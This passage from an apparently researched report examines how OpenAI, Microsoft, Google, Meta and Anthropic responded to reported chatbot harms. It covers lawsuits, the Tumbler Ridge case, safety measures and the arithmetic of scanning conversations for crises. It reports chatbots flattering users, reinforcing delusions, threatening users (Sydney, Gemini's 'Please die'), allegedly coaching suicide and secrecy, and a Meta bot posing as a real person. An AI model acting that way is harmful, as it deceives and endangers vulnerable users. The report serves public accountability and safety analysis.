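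| Safer models for conversations about distress, by late October 2025 | Raine lawsuit | Within about two months |
| Age prediction, from January 2026 | Raine lawsuit | About five months |
| Safety notes shared between chats, May 2026 | OpenAI's admission about long chats, 26 August 2025 | Over eight months |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Raine lawsuit | About a year |

Building a new model takes longer than restoring an old one, which partly explains the difference between three days and five months. But OpenAI could have warned users much sooner, because a warning doesn't require a new model.

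GPT-5 was probably the most important of these changes because it reached nearly everyone. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October 2025 and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

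Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was more critical in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. She tested whether GPT-5 set boundaries, for example by reminding people that it was not a licensed therapist and was not conscious. It largely failed on the most sensitive topics. When her team wrote that they felt overwhelmed and needed ChatGPT to listen, it produced 710 words of advice and never suggested talking to another person. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because a chatbot can get better at recognising distress while still encouraging people to turn to it when they are distressed.

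OpenAI announced a more targeted measure in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it would route some conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had shown that such models follow safety rules more consistently. The measure works only if the software detects the distress.

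In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test its models' behaviour properly before each release. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis. OpenAI also announced there that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. This change came six months after HH and closed much of the gap in testing that had allowed HH to be released.

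The safety notes address danger that builds up across separate chats. A model writes a short factual summary of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and consults only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests of difficult cases, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. But OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 20% to 30%, which would still leave most replies unsafe.

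### Protecting teenagers

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and get a notification if the system detects acute distress. Parents link the accounts by email invitation, so the controls work only if the parent knows about the teenager's account and the teenager cooperates. Character.AI's weekly email to parents had a similar flaw.

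OpenAI's age-prediction software is supposed to reach the other teenagers. It estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and applies stricter rules if so. OpenAI had planned to introduce age checks in December 2025 but started in January 2026.

OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual chats. In October, Common Sense Media reported that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average could still include a small number of teenagers who spend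 many hours a day in conversation, and it is their families who have sued. Laura Zimmerman, who directs youth research at Common Sense Media, also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, much as Luka had restored the old Replika. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had so many users that this was still a large number of people, and some of them campaigned to keep the model.

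For those six months, the people most attached to GPT-4o could still use it, even though OpenAI had publicly admitted that it could miss signs of delusion and dependency. Routing may have protected some of them. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because withdrawing a model abruptly can also hurt people, as the user who complained to the FTC about losing GPT-4o described. Announcing a gradual withdrawal with a fixed end date in August 2025 would have dealt with both problems better than suddenly removing the model and then bringing it back.

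OpenAI also had commercial reasons to please these users. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and so could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo attached to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

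In its August post, OpenAI said that it aims to be useful and not to hold people's attention, and that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. HH had done well on that measure, but a count of returning users does not show whether people return because the chatbot helps them or because they cannot do without it. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 had listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

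### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its own systems found it.

In June 2025 the school shooting suspect had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, which set off automated alerts. OpenAI employees debated whether she posed a real threat. Some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided not to, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Israel National News. OpenAI's rule was to contact police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that the company says it had not identified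 credible or imminent planning.

A strict threshold for reporting users to the police helps protect people who use ChatGPT to write violent fiction or talk about violent thoughts they will never act on, since a mistaken police visit can do serious harm. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should be more open about their policies instead of reporting more users.

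But Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), said the company discovered the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. She promised better detection of people who return after a ban and a direct contact for Canadian police.

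She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible "several months ago". A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the change took effect. If the change came before the shooting, as the letter implies, the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have alerted police in time. Solomon later announced that OpenAI would re-examine old cases, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

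OpenAI was also slow to disclose what it knew, at least to the province. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting and gave them information about the account. But *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that British Columbia officials say the company did not mention it had flagged the account when they met on 11 February, the day after the shooting. The public learned about the flag from *The Wall Street Journal*.

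Victims and families sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in California, where the company has its headquarters. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the company had walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit on 21 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that management refused, and argues that "one telephone call" could have prevented the shooting. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to working with governments and police.

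In court, OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun laws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company added in December that it has no special duty to warn, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

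Those figures are some evidence that the chatbot behaved well, but they also mean that OpenAI's software detected a problem with this user's requests more than 1,800 times. How much that matters depends on what she asked for and on how many of the refusals came after the ban, on her second account.

Outsiders may soon be able to check the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI could not keep all of them sealed (Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). They are due to become public on 8 December, with tactical advice and instructions for making weapons removed, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

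### What the American states allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, and Iowa has also sued. The suits rely on consumer protection laws, which generally let a state sue a company for misleading the public without having to prove that its product caused a particular death.

The states allege that OpenAI undermined safety in pursuit of profit while leading people to believe that ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing, and that the harms were foreseeable. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

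OpenAI publicly admitted in May 2025 that it had released an update without testing it for sycophancy and despite some testers' misgivings. This admission supports the claim that its testing was inadequate at the time, but makes it harder to argue that OpenAI concealed the failure afterwards. The states would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that the company knew about the weakness in long conversations well before it told the public.

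OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may predate ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

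### Rulings so far

OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits in November 2025. By July 2026 it faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

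Some of the newer cases concern medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the conversations happened as alleged, causation may be easier to judge than in the suicide cases, because a doctor can say what stopping a particular drug is likely to do.

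No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or injuries, and most rulings so far have been procedural. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April, a federal judge allowed a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, to continue alongside a related case in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

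In April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep one user's ChatGPT account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account. A woman alleged that the user, her ex-boyfriend, had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her, and that he would return to it now that he had left a mental health facility.

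## How have Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic handled reported harms?

OpenAI has attracted most of the lawsuits, but its rivals also received warnings. Microsoft shortened its chatbot's conversations within days of a newspaper column about the chatbot's disturbing behaviour. A user had complained about similar behaviour nearly three months earlier. Google responded to a threatening message from Gemini with a two-sentence statement. Meta had approved rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, and it removed them when a reporter asked about them. Anthropic is harder to judge, because the searches behind several of the best-known collections of cases did not cover its users.

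### Microsoft and the complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude. When Gupta warned Sydney that he might report it, it answered, "You cannot report me to anyone. No one will listen to you", according to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023). Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what other people saw three months later. Microsoft has confirmed that it began testing Sydney in India in late 2020 and that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

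A Microsoft representative replied on the forum. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who later drew attention to the thread, thought the representative had "no idea what's going on". But Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies like those users had posted since November, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). It is unclear whether Gupta's complaint prompted that work. Microsoft released the new Bing to testers in February 2023 with the fault only partly fixed.

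Within days, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Roose was "deeply unsettled". The chatbot also threatened other testers. The harm was mostly fright, and many of the people affected were journalists and enthusiasts testing the chatbot's limits.

After a week of testing, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that Bing could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. A long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that most people would never see this, and that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. An overall approval rate is of little use for detecting rare but frightening conversations.

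Two days later, on 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start a new topic and Bing cleared the conversation. Microsoft justified the limits in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* with its own data, which showed that most people found their answer within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

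The limit was crude, but it suited the fault because clearing the conversation removes the strange or hostile material that would otherwise shape the next reply. Mehta and colleagues later estimated that a chatbot's delusional messages mostly influence its own later messages, which also suggests that a reset could help. But the limit inconvenienced people who wanted long conversations for harmless reasons.

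Many of those people complained, and four days after imposing the limit, Microsoft raised it to six exchanges per session and 60 a day, with plans to reach 100 a day soon. Luka and OpenAI also responded to users who missed an older version, but they restored the whole product at once. By raising the limit gradually, Microsoft could stop if the disturbing replies returned.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may be right, but Gupta had found one outside the lab and written to Microsoft about it. Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Mollman asked. The company's forum has since gone offline, but the complaint survives in an archived copy, as Willison (2023) noted in a later update.

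The new Bing ran on OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its behaviour started a discussion inside OpenAI about how "misaligned models" might manipulate people. OpenAI did not tell the public until August 2025, two and a half years later, that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Bing became hostile, while ChatGPT often became too agreeable, but Bing's behaviour had still given Microsoft and OpenAI a good reason to test long conversations before every release.

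### Google and the threatening reply

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini told him that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." He told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). His sister, who was sitting next to him, worried about what it might have done to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

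Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", although the meaning of this one was clear. It said the message broke its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It did not explain what had gone wrong, what it had changed or whether anyone else had received such a message.

Some people on Reddit suspected that Reddy had manipulated Gemini into writing the threat, but he said he had done nothing to provoke it. Google was in the best position to settle the matter, but it did not answer specific questions about whether users could manipulate Gemini in this way.

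Google had explained more about an earlier failure, when its AI search answers recommended eating at least one small rock a day. It said then that it had limited the use of satirical and humorous websites in its health answers, which gave outsiders a cause and a remedy to check. The AI Incident Database lists Reddy's case as *Incident 845*, but the entry is based on news reports and can't provide the explanation Google omitted.

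### The Gavalas lawsuit

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, in the first wrongful death case over Gemini. The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas came to believe Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. It also alleges that Gemini sent him there in late September to stage a "catastrophic accident", and that he arrived armed with knives to intercept a truck that never came (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas was going through a divorce and had turned to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games.

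In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered sympathy to the family and acknowledged that "AI models are not perfect". It said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. OpenAI made the same defence in the Raine case. In both cases, the defence is weak because it leaves open what the company did once its software had detected danger.

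The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas's account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence and that Google never intervened, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). Edelson told O'Brien it was not clear whether any of the most alarming conversations had reached a human reviewer. Google's statement does not mention the flags. Google's records should show when each flag occurred and whether anyone read the conversation, and they could be disclosed in discovery. The case was still at an early stage in April 2026.

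That month, Google announced a simpler way for Gemini users to call, text or chat with a crisis line when Gemini detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). Once this option appears, it stays on the screen for the rest of the conversation. Google also said it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, and it promised $30 million over three years to crisis lines around the world.

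Gavalas's father wants the court to order further changes, including making Gemini end conversations about self-harm and banning it from presenting itself as sentient, according to CTV News. Ending the conversation could backfire, because a person in danger might experience it as a rejection. The ban on presenting itself as sentient is easier to defend. Google already has protections to stop Gemini from claiming human attributes when it talks to minors, but the announcement describes no equivalent for adults such as Gavalas.

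Jones Bell and Richardson do not mention the lawsuit from a month earlier. They also do not say how many conversations show signs of a crisis or how well the new training works, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring improvement.

### A chatbot inside a search engine

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google over AI Mode, the chatbot built into its search engine. Their daughter, whom the lawsuit calls Emma, used it on a school laptop. The school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app but not Google Search.

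On their page *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center allege that Emma began using Google's AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They say the chatbot told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. They also say Google alerted neither her parents nor the school.

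On 17 March, the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", and the school contacted Emma's parents. Her mother logged into Emma's account and saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). If this account is right, the school's software raised the alarm when the chatbot company had not.

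Google said it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get round them. Common Sense Media had separately tested Google's AI search features and given them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". The features failed in all five categories of severe harm, for example by missing signs of suicide risk. The tests cannot show what AI Mode wrote to Emma, but they make it more plausible that its safeguards were inadequate.

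Common Sense Media also found that neither parents nor schools could switch these features off. In the week of the lawsuit, Google announced that it would disable some AI tools for students by default, but not the ones in search. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, advised schools to block Google Search altogether. That would protect students from AI Mode but also take away an ordinary tool for schoolwork.

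### Meta's rules on romance with children

Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, so the company could have known of the risk without a user complaint. In August 2025, Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that permitted chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News.

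Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to Meta, the Democratic senator Markey said the change came slightly later, after Reuters had published its report. In either case, Reuters's reporting prompted the change. Meta called the passages an error, but so many departments had approved them that the approval process needs fixing as well as the text.

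Meta's rules show what it was willing to allow, but not how many children had such conversations. Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded records that could help establish that number. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he gave the company until 19 September to provide every version of the rules, a list of the products they covered and its instructions for enforcing them. He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force.

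On the day it published its story about the rules, Reuters also reported the death of a retired man who had been talking to one of Meta's chatbots, a flirtatious female character. According to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, the chatbot convinced him that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York. He had an accident on the trip and died. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death. The chatbot did not directly cause the accident, but he would have had no reason to make the trip without its invitation.

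Meta's later changes concerned teenagers. It promised new limits on sexual conversations with minors (*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*). In October 2025, it announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). On 23 January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to these characters worldwide "in the coming weeks", until it had built a new version with parental controls (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026).

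The suspension also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software flags as likely teenagers. Teenagers kept access to the general assistant, Meta AI, which the company says already has age-appropriate protections, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. A teenager looking for comfort could therefore turn to the assistant instead of a character.

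Fortune (2026) reported that Meta announced the suspension in an update to its October blog post, days before a New Mexico trial over claims that its platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation. The trial may have influenced the timing. Meta gave no date for the new characters but said they would be limited to subjects such as sport and education.

None of these measures would have helped the retired man, because he was an adult and the danger came from a chatbot claiming to be a real person. Meta could forbid its chatbots from making that claim to users of any age without taking away anyone's companion.

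### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic developed an early test for sycophancy and has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18. The age requirement should reduce the number of children at risk, although some will lie about their age.

In December 2025, Anthropic described how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a classifier detects signs that a user may be at risk, the app shows a banner with links to helplines. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long simulated conversations, compared with 56% for an earlier model, Opus 4.1. OpenAI did not give a starting rate when it announced its own improvement for long conversations.

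These results come from simulations, so they do not show what happened to real users who complained. Some of the consumer complaints FedScoop obtained from the FTC are about Anthropic, and the Discord support group described by Michigan Public has members who used Claude. These unverified accounts justify asking Anthropic how many reports of psychological harm it receives, but not concluding that Claude has made anyone ill.

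### Reporting psychological harm today

Suppose the sister in the invented case wants to tell Google that Gemini encouraged her brother's delusions. If her brother were making the report, he could click "Bad response" under a message and choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that this sends the conversation with the report, and that specially trained staff review the feedback. This is better than an emailed complaint without the conversation, because the reviewer can see what Gemini wrote.

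The sister would have more trouble, because she has to sign in and the page offers no separate form for relatives. She could open Gemini under her own account, choose "Report a problem" and describe what happened, but her report would not include her brother's conversation. It would also go to whoever handles complaints about software faults, who might not recognise a psychiatric emergency.

Google does not promise either of them an answer on its page. It says it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting the feedback protects privacy, but it probably makes it harder to ask the brother how he is a month later, or to notice that three reports came from the same person. A company could protect privacy and still follow up by asking people whether they want to be contacted.

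Pupils have fewer ways to give feedback. Someone with a school account can rate a Gemini reply but cannot add a comment or attach anything. In Google's office software, Gemini has a separate "Report abuse" option, and Google lists spam, fraud and illegal content as examples of what to report. A user who has become dependent on the chatbot would struggle to fit that problem into any of these categories.

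ChatGPT has similar gaps, since OpenAI asks users to report violations but does not commit to replying. Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI also let people rate or report individual replies. A thumbs-down may mean the chatbot got a date wrong or told the user to stop taking medication. An easy way to separate the two would be to add "this affected my health or safety" as a reason, along with a form for relatives.

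OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of a crisis, and Anthropic has published research on harmful patterns in Claude's conversations. Both sets of figures come from analysing conversations, so they do not show how many people asked for help or whether anyone answered them. Google's April announcement gave neither kind of figure.

### What silence can mean

Anthropic may have few public cases partly because it has fewer users. If Claude had one-twentieth as many users as ChatGPT and were equally dangerous, an investigation like the one that found nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users would find two or three among Claude's on average, and could easily find none. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's in age or in what they use a chatbot for, which would change the risk.

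Outsiders have also looked less at these companies than at OpenAI. The *New York Times* count and Gizmodo's request for complaints both concerned ChatGPT, and the Danish search of psychiatric notes would have missed a note that mentioned only Claude or Copilot. The FTC sent its 2025 orders to Alphabet and Meta but not to Microsoft or Anthropic. The heirs of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother are suing Microsoft for wrongful death, but O'Brien reports that the suit concerns ChatGPT and names Microsoft as OpenAI's business partner.

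The lack of reports is less reassuring for Google and Meta, because they put chatbots into products that huge numbers of people already use. Emma's lawyers say she never went looking for Gemini and that it appeared in Google Search one day. Her parents might have told a doctor that she spent hours on Google, and a researcher searching medical records for mentions of chatbots would then have missed her.

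## How well can a company find harm by scanning conversations?

A company holds its users' conversations, so it can look for cases like Emma's without waiting for a parent or a school to call. It can use software to count how many conversations contain signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or dependence, including conversations with people who would never file a report. But the company cannot see what happened to anyone after they closed the app, and when a problem is rare, most of the software's alarms may be false.

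### How a scan works

A company first has to define what its software should look for. OpenAI's written definitions, which it calls "taxonomies", describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies to them. A definition of suicidal intent, for example, has to separate a user who has made a plan from one who writes "I want to die" after an embarrassing date, a novelist writing about suicide, or someone worried about a friend. Clinicians then use the definition to label example conversations.

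The company uses these labels to build or check a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. The classifier is often another language model with the definition in its instructions. The company runs it over a sample of real conversations and estimates what share contain the problem. It then trains the chatbot to reply better, scans a new sample and compares the results.

In early 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, but that October it published results from a process much like this one. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating ChatGPT's.

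### How many people OpenAI found

OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At that size, the first group would be about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each.

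Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* referred to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The total could be as high as 2.4 million, or only 1.2 million if the same people show both signs. These figures are also weekly, and the yearly total depends on whether the same people are counted each week. If the same people talked about suicide every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be more than 60 million.

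OpenAI has been slower to update its estimates of the share of users in crisis than its user count. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many were in crisis. In August, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the October share to the new total, estimating that 1.35 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. That estimate assumes the share had not changed in ten months, although OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

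The 0.07% psychosis figure may also leave out many of the people whose cases first caused alarm, since most of them reportedly had delusions alone. OpenAI's taxonomy lists an isolated delusion as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania, and OpenAI does not say whether the figure includes isolated delusions.

### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI puts the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of these messages (its recall, or sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the others (its specificity). A million messages contain 100 true cases, and the classifier flags 99 of them. But it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged messages are true cases, so the classifier's precision is about 1%.

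OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where it compares its task to testing for a rare disease. It says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It does not give the precision or recall of its own classifiers.

Anyone who only counted the flags in this example would conclude that 1% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, a hundred times the true rate. To arrive at 0.01%, OpenAI must have used a far more specific classifier or corrected for the classifier's mistakes, perhaps by having people check a sample of the flags, but outsiders cannot tell which.

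A change in the number of true cases would be even harder to notice. If that number doubled, the flags would rise from 10,098 to 10,196, or about 1%. They would rise about as much if the classifier's specificity fell from 99% to 98.99%, which could happen if a television drama got many people talking about psychosis.

Checking the flagged messages with a second, equally accurate classifier helps a great deal. It keeps 98 true cases and 100 false alarms, so about half of the remaining flags are real. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may wrongly flag a user who is writing a story with a paranoid narrator.

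How many false alarms a company can accept depends on how it responds to a flag. Showing a helpline number to 99 people who don't need it for each person who does is a nuisance, but sending the police to 99 people who were never in danger would be indefensible.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a response between these extremes. An adult user can choose someone for OpenAI to alert in a crisis, if that person agrees. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and the contact receives a message only if the reviewers share the concern. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour and concedes that "no system is perfect".

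Reviewers can remove false alarms, but only if there are enough reviewers. At the hypothetical classifier's error rate, a service with a billion messages a day would produce about 10 million flags daily. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up.

Reviewers also never see the cases that the software missed. In the example above, the classifier misses one true case in a million messages, and someone would have to read nearly all of the unflagged messages to be sure of finding it. The public does not know how often OpenAI's systems fail to alert parents, or how long alerts take to arrive, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert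 parents*, covered a report in October that the alerts had failed.

Complaints give a company an easy way to look for cases its classifier missed. When a user or a relative reports a serious harm, the company can check whether the classifier had flagged the conversation. People who complain are not typical of everyone harmed, so this check would not measure exactly what share of harmful conversations the classifier catches. But if the classifier had missed half of the conversations behind serious complaints, the company would know it had a problem. A company that scans conversations therefore still needs a good way to receive reports.

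### Distress, bad replies and harm

OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and suicidal planning include distress from any cause. The company points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so some of ChatGPT's users will always have them. The estimate of 1.2 million for suicidal planning therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT made that many people suicidal. The company's argument is weaker for emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which can only develop through using it.

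A user's mood does not show whether the chatbot's reply was good or dangerous, so OpenAI also measured ChatGPT's replies. It said that its October 2025 model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI gave no starting rate for ordinary use, as with its later figures for long conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how many bad replies remained.

OpenAI also tested the model on difficult conversations, using both software and clinicians as judges. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the method:

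| Subject of the conversation | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall in the automated test | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated column is calculated from OpenAI's published scores. On psychosis and mania, for instance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of unacceptable ones fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

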